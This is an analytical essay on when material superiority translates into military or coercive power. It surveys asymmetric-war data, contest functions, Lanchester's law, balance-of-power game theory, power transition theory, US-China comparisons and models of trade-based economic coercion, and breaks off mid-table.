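Force employment can explain defeats in conventional battles, but in many of the wars that strong states lost, the enemy avoided such battles. Ivan Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), studied 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. The stronger side won 71.5% of them overall, but its success rate fell from 88% in 1800–1849 to 80% in 1850–1899, 65% in 1900–1949 and 49% in 1950–1999.

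Arreguin-Toft measured strength in these figures by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, because output data do not go back far enough. He halved the strong side's score to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the halved score was still at least five times the weak side's. By this measure, China was far stronger than Britain in 1839. The figures therefore show that an advantage in people and troops often fails to bring victory. They are weaker evidence about wealth, although the strong side in many of the later wars was also much richer.

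The twentieth-century decline in the strong side's win rate is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. Arreguin-Toft counts 43 wars in each half of the century, so seven more victories for the strong side after 1950 would have eliminated the decline. Superpowers supplied many weak sides during the Cold War, which complicates the comparison. A weak state that expects to lose may also give in without fighting, which would leave a disproportionate number of wars in which the weak side had a real chance.

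Arreguin-Toft argues that results depend on how the two sides' strategies interact. When both sides fought in the same way, for instance with one regular army attacking another, the strong side won about 77% of the time. When their approaches differed, as when a regular army fought guerrillas who avoided battle, it won about 37% of the time. Strategy may not be the only cause of this gap. A movement can usually wage a guerrilla war only if it has difficult terrain and local support, and both would help it under any strategy.

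Defenders of the economic view reply that strong states lose small wars because they commit so little to them. In 1975 Andrew Mack argued that the weaker side is usually fighting for survival, while the stronger side can survive a defeat and gives up when the war becomes unpopular at home. Vietnam fits this description. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the war cost the United States about 2.3% of its output at the peak in 1968. About 58,000 Americans died, or 0.03% of the population. The Vietnamese government later put communist military deaths at 1.1 million, from a much smaller population.

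Limited effort is only part of the explanation. America's 2.3% was more than $20 billion a year, several times North Vietnam's entire output, yet the United States could not create a South Vietnamese government that could survive without American troops. It could have spent more and invaded the North, but that risked war with China, as had happened in Korea. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan argues that strong states do worst when their aim depends on the other side's cooperation. In 1991 the United States and its allies could drive Iraq out of Kuwait by force alone, whereas in Vietnam American leaders needed Hanoi to stop fighting and the South Vietnamese to support their own government.

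Arreguin-Toft objects that unequal stakes may explain why strong states lose but cannot explain why they began to lose more often. European empires could also have survived losing most of their colonial wars in the nineteenth century, yet they usually won them. The argument about stakes also becomes circular if the only evidence that a state lacked resolve is that it lost. The share of output each side commits is a better test, because observers can measure it before the war ends. By 1943 five of the six great powers in the Second World War were committing more than 40% of their national income, and the ratio of outputs was a good guide to who would win. The ratio was a poor guide in Vietnam, where the richer side committed a few per cent and wanted something that firepower could not secure. Contest functions, the formulas economists use to model a side's chance of winning, therefore start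 from the resources each side commits, so a state with ten times its rival's output has no advantage in resources if it commits 3% and the rival commits 30%.

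## More than half of all resources: the majority threshold

Suppose that every state commits everything it has. The argument that a majority holder, a state with more than half of the world's resources, could then conquer all the rest needs four premises:

1. Every actor turns resources into force at the same rate.
2. The force of allies adds up.
3. The side with more force always wins, at no cost to itself.
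4. The winner takes everything the loser had.

Under these premises, an actor with 51 of 100 units ends up with all 100, because the others have only 49 even if they all join together, whereas an actor with 49 can lose everything to a coalition of the rest. The reasoning is valid, so whether holding more than half matters in practice depends on how close each premise is to the truth.

### How decisive a contest has to be

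The best-known contest function is the one that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbyists competing for a government favour. A side that commits A against an opponent's B wins with probability

Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. If m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources committed. The larger m is, the more a small lead matters. The majority argument in effect assumes that m is infinite.

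| Exponent | Chance with 51% of resources | Chance with 60% | Share needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 52% | 69% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | about 55% |

Near an even split, each extra percentage point of resources raises a side's chance of winning by about m percentage points, where m is the exponent. With an exponent of 1 or 2, the chance of winning therefore doesn't jump when a side passes half. Even with an exponent of 10, a side with 51% of resources loses two times in five.

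Economic size probably matters more in a long war than in a single battle. Suppose the larger side has a 60% chance of winning each battle, both sides replace their losses, and whoever wins most of 101 independent battles wins the war. The larger side then wins the war about 98% of the time, as it would in a single contest with an exponent of 10. This fits Harrison's view that economic size mattered more in the Second World War once the Axis had failed to win quickly.

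In the unequal wars Arreguin-Toft studied, by contrast, the stronger side had at least five times its opponent's strength and won 71.5% of the time, which implies an exponent of no more than about 0.6. At that value, a 60–40 split gives the larger side only a 56% chance of winning. But he measured the resources states had, while the formula uses the resources they committed, so the true exponent is probably higher. Nobody has a reliable estimate of it for wars in general.

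### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what happens when two forces shoot at each other and every unit can pick its targets. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. The larger force therefore destroys the smaller one faster and faster, as fewer enemies remain to shoot back. If the units on both sides are equally good, the quantity

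A² − B²

stays constant throughout the battle, and the winner's survivors number the square root of it. A force of 60 wipes out a force of 40 and has about 45 left. To hold its own, the force of 40 would need units 2.25 times as effective.

Half is a true threshold under this law because the larger side always wins. But a bare majority is enough only if no third party can beat what remains of the winner. A force of 51 that destroys a force of 49 has only 14 units left, so a third party that stayed out of the fight with 15 could then defeat it.

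The law also implies that a state with 40% of all forces can defeat allies who hold the other 60% if they fight separately. Three states with 20 units each can together beat a state with 40. But if the larger state fights them one at a time, it destroys all three, with about 35 units left after the first battle, 28 after the second and 20 after the third.

The evidence for the square law is thin. In 1954 J. H. Engel used it to reproduce the daily American losses on Iwo Jima, but he took the loss rates from the same battle. When researchers later fitted Lanchester's equations to daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, no version matched the data well, partly because attackers and defenders lose men at different rates and those rates change during a battle.

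### Why a state might stop at exactly half

Lanchester's equations leave out the decision to fight. States choose their allies, and an ally may later attack them. In the 1980s several political scientists modeled the balance of power as games in which states foresee this.

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first. In their basic game, a coalition needs more than half of all resources to defeat the others, and fighting uses up no resources. Suppose three states hold 120, 100 and 80 units, so any two can destroy the third. The two larger states threaten the smallest.

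| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| After States 1 and 2 divide State 3 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| After State 3 cedes 30 to State 1 | 150 | 100 | 50 |

State 2 can't let State 1 take more than 30 from State 3, because State 1 would then have more than half of all resources and could destroy State 2 as well. So State 1 can gain at most 30 from a war, and State 3 can save itself by offering that amount in advance. State 3 makes the offer to State 1 because it would have to give State 2 50 for the same result. Once State 1 has 150, half of the total, State 2 has every reason to stop helping it, and States 2 and 3 can hold it off together with the other 150.

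A holding of exactly half can stabilise the system. Its owner is safe because the others can't muster more than half against it, but it can't conquer them if they unite. They have the strongest possible motive to do so, because they know they would lose their independence if the owner gained one more unit.

*The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of stability, which this example illustrates. A system has system stability if no state risks losing its sovereignty, and resource stability if holdings change only because some economies grow faster than others. Holdings of 120, 100 and 80 have only system stability, because State 3 survives but has to give up resources. Holdings of 150, 100 and 50 have both. In the theory, a state that no coalition needs has no such protection. If the holdings are 100, 100, 90 and 10, any two of the three larger states have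 a majority, so the smallest is never needed, like Luxembourg in the old EEC Council, and the others can absorb it.

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, reached similar conclusions in a game where attacks take time and states can switch sides partway through. A victim attacked by two states defends itself against only one of them. The other advances unopposed and gets closer to half of all resources, until its partner has to switch sides and rescue the victim. The victim survives because its attackers cannot stop each other from taking too much. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be a real example.

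Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, that systems of three are the most stable, and that unequal peaceful distributions are more stable than equal ones. He also found that binding agreements can make a system less stable. If States 1 and 2 could commit to stopping at 150 each, neither would need to fear the other, and State 3 would disappear.

Wagner points out that the peaceful transfer of 30 works only if State 2 has no chance to respond before it is complete. Otherwise, State 2 can offer State 3 an alliance against State 1, which State 3 will prefer to transferring the resources. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that war among three states can be an equilibrium even when they are well informed and can keep their promises. In the usual theory of bargaining, two such states always have some deal that both prefer to war.

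Concessions also change the next negotiation. If a small transfer greatly improves the receiver's military odds, the receiver can then demand more, and the weaker state loses its resources piece by piece. If transfers change the odds only slightly, the demands stop at some division both states can accept. Exact equality at half is also hard to maintain outside a model, because no government can measure its rivals' resources exactly, and a state that reaches half and then grows faster than the others passes it without a war. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) claim only that a balance of power protects every state in at least one abstract world, which they liken to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

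### Halves and quarters

*Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) analyses a game in which wealth is the only source of power and any coalition with more than half of it can take everything. Two kinds of division are completely secure in this game, one where a single player owns everything and one where two players own half each.

A larger group of divisions is stable in a weaker sense defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. No coalition can change one division in the group into another, but for every division outside the group, some coalition can change it into one inside. Here the group consists of equal divisions among two, four, eight or any other power of two players, and divisions in which one player has exactly half.

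In Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006), a coalition can rob any less powerful coalition at no cost and with certain success, and no one else intervenes. If a coalition's power is its total wealth, the robbers no longer need a majority of all wealth, only more than their victims. In a stable division, each player then has everything, nothing, or a share of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. With three players, a division is stable only if one player has everything, two have half each, or one has half and the others a quarter each.

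Three equal shares are unstable, because two players can rob the third and settle at half each. Four equal shares are stable, even if no law protects anyone. If two players attacked a third, they would expect to take the fourth player's quarter next and end with half each. The fourth player foresees this and joins the victim, so each side has half the resources and the attack is deterred.

The state with 80 units in the earlier example does worse under these rules. The players with 120 and 100 rob it, finish with 150 each and have no reason to go further. Even a division of 150, 100 and 50 would not last, because the second player can rob the third while the first, whose half is safe either way, does nothing. Only 150, 75 and 75 would last. The survival of small states in these games therefore depends on whether an attacker needs more than half of all resources or only more than its victim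 has.

Neither of these games includes production, but Jordan adds it in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*. He considers a redistribution of land that would raise total output. The gains could in principle compensate the landowners, but they block the change because they may lack the power to insist on payment once they have given up the land. States close to the majority threshold could face the same problem, since trade that enriches both partners may push one of them past half of all resources.

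### Why the strongest member can end up with nothing

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) applies similar reasoning to juntas and ruling parties, where members can kill or expel one another and no promise is binding. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half the power in the current ruling coalition can remove the rest, and the survivors may then turn on each other. Members want first to survive, and second to belong to a small coalition in which their share of the spoils is larger.

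A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it can both remove the others and be safe afterwards. Two members of unequal power never form a self-enforcing coalition, because the stronger removes the weaker. Three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 form one because, although any two could remove the third, the weaker of the two would then be removed by the stronger, so it refuses to take part.

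If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, it is twice as strong as anyone else and has 45% of the total. It could form a majority with any one or two of the others, but they would have at most 9 between them, so it could remove them later. The other three have 12 together, just enough for a majority, and they are safe with one another, so they remove the strongest member. If the fourth member had 13 instead of 10, it would have more than half of the total and would remove all of them.

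Half is as sharp a threshold here as in the original argument, but below half, gaining power can make a member's position worse. With a power of 4.5 instead of 10, the fourth member would survive, and the member with 5 would be eliminated instead. A member in the fourth's position might benefit from giving up some power, if the others could be sure that the power was really gone.

The fall of Lavrenti Beria looks like a case of this. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria controlled the Soviet secret police and was perhaps the most dangerous man in the leadership. His colleagues combined to arrest him in June, and the state executed him in December. Later events fit the model less well, because in the model the survivors of a purge are safe with one another. By 1957 Nikita Khrushchev had pushed out Malenkov and Molotov, two of his partners against Beria. In a real leadership, power changes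 after each purge, and members misjudge it.

Members of a junta also have to guess how much power each of them has, and governments have to guess how strong each other's armies are, so an actor may wrongly believe it has passed the majority threshold.

### Destruction, distance and defence

The premise that war destroys nothing is false for every large war. Suppose an actor with 60 of 100 units attacks the rest, the war destroys some fraction of everything, and the winner takes what is left. With an exponent of 1, the attacker has a 60% chance of winning, so if the war destroyed nothing, it would end up with an average of 60 units, the same as it started with. Any destruction therefore makes the attack a loss on average. With an exponent of 2, the attacker gains on average if the war destroys less than 13% of the total, and with an exponent of 10, if it destroys less than 39%.

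Winners also cannot take everything. If the winner in this example gets 35% of what the loser had, about the fraction of output that Germany took from occupied France, it gains from attacking with an exponent of 10 only if destruction is below about 18%. An actor that could probably defeat everyone else may therefore still be better off leaving them alone.

Defenders often need less force than attackers. If an attacker needs k times the defender's force, the share it needs to beat everyone else together is

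k / (k + 1)

That share is half when k is 1, two-thirds when k is 2 and three-quarters when k is 3. Soldiers use three to one as a rule of thumb for breaking through a prepared position, but it applies to one stretch of front, and an attacker with fewer troops overall can still reach that ratio by massing them there. The ratio for a whole war is probably lower and depends on the technology of the time.

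Distance also raises the threshold. The economist Kenneth Boulding pointed out in 1962 that a state's strength falls as it fights further from home, because it has to spend more on transport and supply. If only half of an attacker's force reaches the battlefield, it needs two-thirds of all resources to match the others when they have no defensive advantage, and about 86% when they have a three-to-one advantage. The majority threshold therefore depends on geography and weapons, and is one half when neither gives one side an advantage.

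Which countries can hold the balance also depends on geography. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, added unequal abilities to attack and defend to their theory and found that only certain countries can act as the balancer in a stable system, as Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The Channel and a large navy let Britain choose which side to support on the continent with less risk of invasion than any of the countries it helped or opposed, a freedom that a state surrounded by neighbours does not have.

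### Allies who hold back

All these games depend on the threatened states combining when it matters. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, held that when one state or coalition accumulates too much power, others will oppose it. But resistance benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each would like the others to do the fighting.

A contest with an exponent of 1 shows how much this can cost. An attacker wants the 60 units that three other states hold in equal parts. If the three acted as one, each side would find it worthwhile to spend 15, and the attacker would have a 50% chance. If each of the three instead weighs its spending against only its own 20 units and takes the others' efforts as given, they spend 3.75 between them. The attacker spends 11.25 and wins 75% of the time. It may hold only 40% of the total itself. (The calculation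 assumes that the attacker risks nothing but what it spends.)

The Chinese state of Qin had this kind of success between 230 and 221 BC, when it conquered its six rivals one after another. They had allied against it before, but Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, and Qi, the last to fall, stood by while the other five were losing. More than a century later, the historian Sima Qian wrote that Qin's old heartland had three-tenths of the population and six-tenths of the wealth of the Chinese world. Nobody can check those figures, but if they are roughly right for Qin's own time, Qin held most of the wealth and still took care never to fight all its rivals at once.

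Some states go further than standing aside and join the stronger side. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller argues that theorists of balancing overlook states that join a likely winner for gain. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already close to defeat. Such opportunism can give an aggressor a majority it lacked at the start.

Partners in a defensive alliance are sometimes long-standing foes, who have to weigh the threat from the common enemy against the risk of a dispute with each other (Niou and Zeigler 2019, *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*). This rivalry can break up an alliance, but it can also reduce free riding, because a state that expects to quarrel with its ally later has a reason to arm now, and it can use the same weapons against the common enemy.

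### When the majority is a bloc

The majority argument treats the holder as a single actor. A state with more than half of all resources might come close to that, although civil wars have divided states that no foreign enemy could have beaten, such as Rome in the first century BC. A bloc is much less likely to act as one.

Suppose two allied states have 35 and 25 units of resources and face a third with 40. Together, the allies have 60% and could destroy their enemy, but the stronger ally could then destroy the weaker one. By the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues, the weaker ally therefore refuses to join the attack, and all three states survive. The alliance can still defend itself, because both members lose if the state with 40 conquers either of them. It could use its 60% for conquest only if the weaker ally were assured of being safe afterwards, for example by a shared army that neither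 member could turn against the other.

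## Parity with a rival and primacy over all others

No state today has half of the world's resources, so most writing on great powers compares a state with its nearest rival instead of with everyone else combined. The comparison ranges from parity, where the two are equal, to primacy, where the leader is so far ahead that no other state can compete with it. Neither depends directly on the leader's share of the total. A state with 25% of world output is at parity if another state also has 25%, but far ahead if the next largest has 5%.

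### Why an equal might be dangerous

Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. Kugler and Tammen's *Regional Challenge*, written in the early 2000s, describes a pyramid with one dominant nation at the top and great, middle and small powers below it. The dominant nation keeps its place by leading a coalition of states that like the existing rules on trade, borders and alliances. A state that grew strong only after others had written those rules may get less from them than it thinks it deserves. While it is weak, it would lose a war, so it complains and waits. Once it has caught up, it has a fair chance of winning.

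War therefore requires both an opportunity and a motive. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (Lemke and Werner, 1996) treats parity as the opportunity and dissatisfaction with the existing order as the motive.

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler counted two states as equal when the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's output. They chose this figure as a working definition rather than deriving it from a model. The contest function in the previous section gives some support for it, but only if wars are very decisive. With an exponent of 10, a challenger's chance of winning is 10% with 80% of the leader's resources, 50% with equal resources and 90% with 125%, so the result starts to be in doubt at roughly 80%. With an exponent of 1, the challenger already has a 44% chance at 80%, and that level is not a threshold.

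Balance-of-power theorists think equality keeps the peace, because neither side can expect an easy victory, and that a state with a large lead is the one to fear. Power transition theorists answer that such a state already has the rules it wants, and that nobody else is strong enough to attack it. The first school therefore advises governments to match a rival's strength, and the second advises them to stay well ahead of it. Kugler and Tammen add that the leader should try to satisfy a challenger before it catches up, and they proposed bringing China into a security alliance like NATO.

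### How often parity has led to war

Organski and Kugler tested the theory on the strongest states between 1860 and 1975. They divided the years into periods of about two decades, paired the leading contenders in each period, and recorded whether each pair fought a major war.

| Relation between the two contenders | Pairs | Pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
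| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

If overtaking had nothing to do with war, the chance that all five fighting pairs would fall in the bottom row would be less than 2%. But that calculation treats the pairs as independent, even though some fought in the same world war. Half of the overtakings also occurred without war. Organski and Kugler found no link between overtaking and war among the lesser great powers.

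Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama later reported that overtaking predicted war among all the major powers. De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) repeated this analysis in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, using GDP and the composite index of capabilities, and trying different lists of major powers. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended on the measure and the list.

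Larger samples include weak states as well as strong ones. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared pairs of states in nearly 200,000 pair-years between 1816 and 1965. War was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, though this mattered much less than whether the two were neighbours. This supports the idea that a large lead discourages war, but it doesn't test the 80% line, because a pair at 50% and a pair at 95% both lack an overwhelming leader. Even the broader link between parity and conflict may reflect the conditions in which states were founded. States that became independent together often started out with similar strength and unsettled borders, and the relation between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappears after controlling for these founding conditions.

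Individual cases are just as debatable. On Maddison's figures, Germany's output passed Britain's a few years before 1914, which fits power transition theory, but only if Britain is counted without its empire. The Soviet Union never reached half of American output, so a power transition theorist would say the Cold War never became a direct war because the challenger was too weak. Waltz thought war was avoided because the two sides were balanced, as they were on the composite index.

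American output passed Britain's in the 1870s without a war, and the usual explanation is that the United States was a satisfied challenger. Rauch, in *Beyond Peace and War* (2015), doubts that a transition took place, because the United States kept out of European politics for decades after its economy became the largest. He adds a third condition, the will to use power internationally, and argues that a leader can also grow dissatisfied with an order it created. These changes make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because almost any peaceful overtaking can be explained by a lack of motive or will.

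Nobody has a good independent measure of how satisfied a state is or how committed it is to change. Lemke and Werner infer commitment from extraordinary military build-ups, but states also arm because they expect to be attacked. Kugler and Tammen concede that little is known about what makes a state satisfied or dissatisfied.

### Speed instead of level

Economists and political scientists who study bargaining ask why the two states do not agree on a new division when their strengths change, since some deal should leave both better off than war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon answered that a rising state may be unable to make a believable promise not to ask for more later. Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

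Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. If they fight a war, each side loses 100 and the winner keeps the territory permanently. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 40% chance next year.

- If it fights now, it can expect 70% of 1,000, less the cost of 100, which is 600.
- If it waits, the rising state can hold it next year to what it could get by fighting then, which is 40% of 900 less 100, or 260. Even if the rising state hands over everything the territory yields this year, the declining state ends up with only 360.

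The declining state therefore attacks, even though a permanent 70–30 split would have left both sides better off than war. The rising state would promise that split today, but next year it would have no reason to keep its word.

The threshold in this calculation is how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 69% next year, waiting would be worth 621 and it would keep the peace. The break-even point is a fall to about 67%. Whether the rising state overtakes the declining one doesn't matter, since a fall from 95% to 65% also provokes an attack even though the rising state is still much weaker. If fighting cost each side more than 600, the declining state would accept its decline. Nuclear weapons probably make war costly enough to have this effect.

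Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) also examines the level of power, using a model in which neither state knows how much the other minds the costs of war. In the model, the risk of war is lowest when the division of territory matches what each side could expect from fighting, whether that division is equal or lopsided. Dissatisfaction can then be defined fairly exactly as a state's position when it could expect more from a war, after subtracting the costs, than it has now.

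The crisis of 1914 fits both theories. German, British and Russian output were within about 6% of one another in 1913, so the three were at parity. Russia was also due to complete a large army programme by 1917, and in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that it would be better to fight before then. On the bargaining view, the pace of Russian rearmament mattered more than the size of the Russian economy.

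### When one state has no equal

Several definitions of a one-power, or unipolar, system rely on a fixed share. David Rapkin, William Thompson and Jon Christopherson proposed in 1979 that a system is unipolar if one state holds at least half of the great powers' combined capabilities, and bipolar if two states hold at least a quarter each. The total leaves out small and middle powers, so a state can pass the unipolar test with far less than half of the world's resources.

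In *Seapower in Global Politics* (1988), George Modelski and Thompson counted only navies, because in their account a world power is the state that can act across the oceans. That state must have at least half of the global powers' most important warships. These were ships of the line in the eighteenth century and include aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines today. They found that Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and then the United States held such leads after long global wars.

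The next table applies the 1979 rule to seven states: the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. The 2006 figures come from Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth's *World Out of Balance* (2008). The later figures use IMF forecasts of 2026 output and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of 2024 military spending.

| Share of the seven states' total | US, 2006 | China, 2006 | US, latest | China, latest |
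|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at market rates | 46% | 9% | about 44% | about 29% |
| Military spending at market rates | 66% | 6% | 57% | 18% |

The world had one pole in 2006 when measured by military spending, and it still does. Measured by output, it now has two, because China's share has passed a quarter. The American share of output was just short of half even near the height of the country's lead, and it has hardly changed. China gained mostly at the expense of Japan and the Europeans.

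Wohlforth avoided a fixed percentage. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) calls a system unipolar if the leader is so strong that the others cannot form a counterbalance, and argues that such a system is durable and peaceful. Most writers of the 1990s disagreed that it would last, as Nuno Monteiro recounts in *Unrest Assured* (2011), and Waltz expected new great powers to restore the balance soon. Wohlforth argued that balancing becomes less likely as the lead grows. Rivals combine when the lead is below some threshold, but above it each expects a coalition to fail and sees more benefit in good relations with the leader. The United States also benefits from the oceans that separate it from the other great powers, which usually worry more about one another.

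For about two decades events matched Wohlforth's prediction, since no great-power alliance formed against the United States after 1991. But the absence of such an alliance can't show that the American lead was large enough to prevent one, because other states may have felt no threat or may have relied on nuclear weapons for their safety. The definition also leads to a circular argument if the only evidence that balancing is impossible is that nobody tries it. The claim about peace has held up less well. Monteiro points out that the United States was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War, always against much weaker opponents. Wohlforth's argument, however, concerned wars between great powers, and there were none.

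Scholars debating the present balance of power disagree over definitions in the same way. Borges compares several definitions of polarity and finds that the system is still unipolar when measured by military reach across the world's seas, air and space, but that the United States is only slightly ahead of China in leading industries. The naval rule also suggests unipolarity if it counts only large ships, since the United States has eleven nuclear-powered carriers and China has three conventionally powered ones, but not if it counts every warship equally.

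Shifrinson argues that unipolarity is over and that a state can count as a pole with fewer resources than crude totals suggest it needs. The Soviet case supports this, since the country was widely treated as a superpower despite having a much smaller economy than the United States. One of Lind's tests for great powers is GDP, with the threshold based on past great powers. The middle half of them had a GDP between 17 and 45% of the leading state's, with a median of 27%. At market rates, China is far above that range and Germany, the third-largest economy, is just below it, so only the United States and China pass this test. At PPP, India falls within the range and passes too.

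### Has China reached parity?

Whether China has crossed the 80% line depends almost entirely on what is being compared.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| Composite index of capabilities, 2016 | about 170% |
| GDP at PPP, 2026 | 137% |
| GDP, the IMF's 60–40 blend of market rates and PPP | 94% |
| GDP at market rates, 2026 | 66% |
| GDP × GDP per head, at PPP | about 45% |
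| Military spending at market rates, 2024 | 31% |
| GDP × GDP per head, at market rates | about 11% |

Estimates of when China reaches parity with the United States differ just as widely. On the composite index, China drew level in the 1990s, or in 2004 according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*. At PPP, its GDP passed 80% of America's around 2010. On the broader index used in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022), China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 of 29 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. At market rates, China will overtake the United States in the mid-2030s at the earliest, and may never do so, according to 9DASHLINE's *The problem is not a power transition*. China's GDP at market rates has moved further below the 80% line, from about three-quarters of America's in 2021 to two-thirds now.

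Measured by GDP at PPP, the period that power transition theorists consider dangerous began more than a decade ago, and it has so far passed without war. This is consistent with the theory, which holds that only about half of overtakings lead to war. But the timing of overtakings is hard to forecast. Kugler and Tammen expected China to need another thirty to fifty years, and at PPP it needed little more than ten. If America's allies are counted too, China is still short of parity, with about two-thirds of the G7's output at PPP and two-fifths at market rates.

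The outcome of a war over Taiwan would depend on the forces each side could bring to the western Pacific, which global totals don't measure. Kugler and Tammen estimated that American superiority in Asia would last about 25 years, until the late 2020s. If a dollar of military spending bought both countries the same amount of force and China kept all of its forces near home, 2024 spending figures imply that China would match the United States in the region if the United States could bring less than a third of its forces there.

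## Near-total control of one input: chokepoints and economic coercion

A state can put pressure on another without fighting it, by threatening to stop trading with it. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, Albert Hirschman explained why such threats often work in only one direction. Voluntary trade benefits both sides, but it can still give one power over the other because the gains need not be equal. The side that could more easily do without the trade can threaten to end it, and the side that would suffer more has a reason to give way.

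Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe was his main example. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. If the trade had stopped, Germany would have had to buy its tobacco elsewhere, but Bulgaria would have lost the market for most of its exports. Germany had encouraged this dependence by paying its neighbours more than the world price for their crops, in marks they could spend only in Germany.

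Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that German trade policy had only a small effect by itself. South-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and exploitation on a massive scale generally began with military occupation. These findings weaken the claim that Germany used trade to take its neighbours' wealth. They are weaker evidence about political influence, because Germany could have gained influence by trading on generous terms. A larger partner can also threaten to stop trading whether or not it planned the dependence.

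### What a target loses by refusing

*A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), turns Hirschman's idea into a model. In the model, a dominant state, or hegemon, threatens to withhold its inputs if a target refuses its demand. The hegemon's power is the difference between how well off the target is with those inputs and without them, as in the earlier example of an income that would fall from 100 to 90.

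A hegemon can widen the gap between its own inputs and the alternatives by making its own more attractive, for example through subsidies, or by making the alternatives worse. When the United States pressed European firms to stop buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, each firm that complied made the equipment less useful to the others and less valuable in countries that the United States could not pressure directly.

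Threats are stronger when combined. Suppose a country would gain 6 by defaulting on a foreign loan. Losing access to the lender's future loans would cost it 4, and losing access to the lender's machinery would cost it 5. Neither threat alone would prevent a default, but both together would. China's Belt and Road Initiative combines loans, construction projects and manufactured goods in this way, so a government that defaults risks losing all of them. The borrower can benefit too, because a lender that can punish default is willing to lend more.

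### Why power rises steeply near full control

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by the same economists (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), derives a formula for the gap. It assumes that a firm buys versions of an input from several foreign countries and can substitute between them with a fixed elasticity, σ. If one version's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the firm buys about σ% less of it relative to the other. The formula requires σ to be greater than 1.

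Under this assumption, the price of the whole foreign basket, raised to the power 1 − σ, is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of the firm's spending. If the hegemon withholds versions that make up a share s of the spending, only a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. The price of the basket is therefore multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

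and the logarithm of this increase is

−log(1 − s) / (σ − 1)

In the simplest case, where the firm spends fixed fractions of its budget on home and foreign inputs, its loss in profits is this expression times the fraction of the budget spent on foreign versions of the input, times 4. The 4 comes from assuming that profits are a fifth of sales, so that a 1% rise in the cost of all inputs lowers profits by about 4%.

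The table shows the logarithm and the resulting price increases for the elasticities Clayton and colleagues use (6 for most goods and services and 1.78 for finance).

| Share controlled | −log(1 − s) | Price multiplied by, most goods | Price multiplied by, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.5 | about 370 |

Power rises steeply near full control because the target's position depends on how much supply the hegemon does not control. Each halving of this remaining supply adds 0.7 to the logarithm. Raising the hegemon's share from 50 to 60% cuts the remaining supply by a fifth and adds 0.2, while raising it from 85 to 95% cuts the remaining supply by two-thirds and adds 1.1.

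How easily a country can replace an input matters as much as how much of it another country controls. With these elasticities, controlling half of a country's foreign finance does about as much damage, per dollar the country spends on it, as controlling 99% of an ordinary good. As the elasticity of substitution (σ) approaches 1, controlling even a small share can do enormous harm, because the target cannot replace one supplier's version with another's.

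### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

Clayton and colleagues applied a fuller version of the formula, in which firms can also switch to home suppliers, to trade and production data for 2019. They estimated the power of the United States and China, each alone and with its allies. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and several other rich economies. The table shows the loss of profits if the hegemon cut off everything it supplies, with the part due to finance in brackets. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for small losses, though 37 log points is a loss of 31%.

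| Target | United States | American coalition | China |
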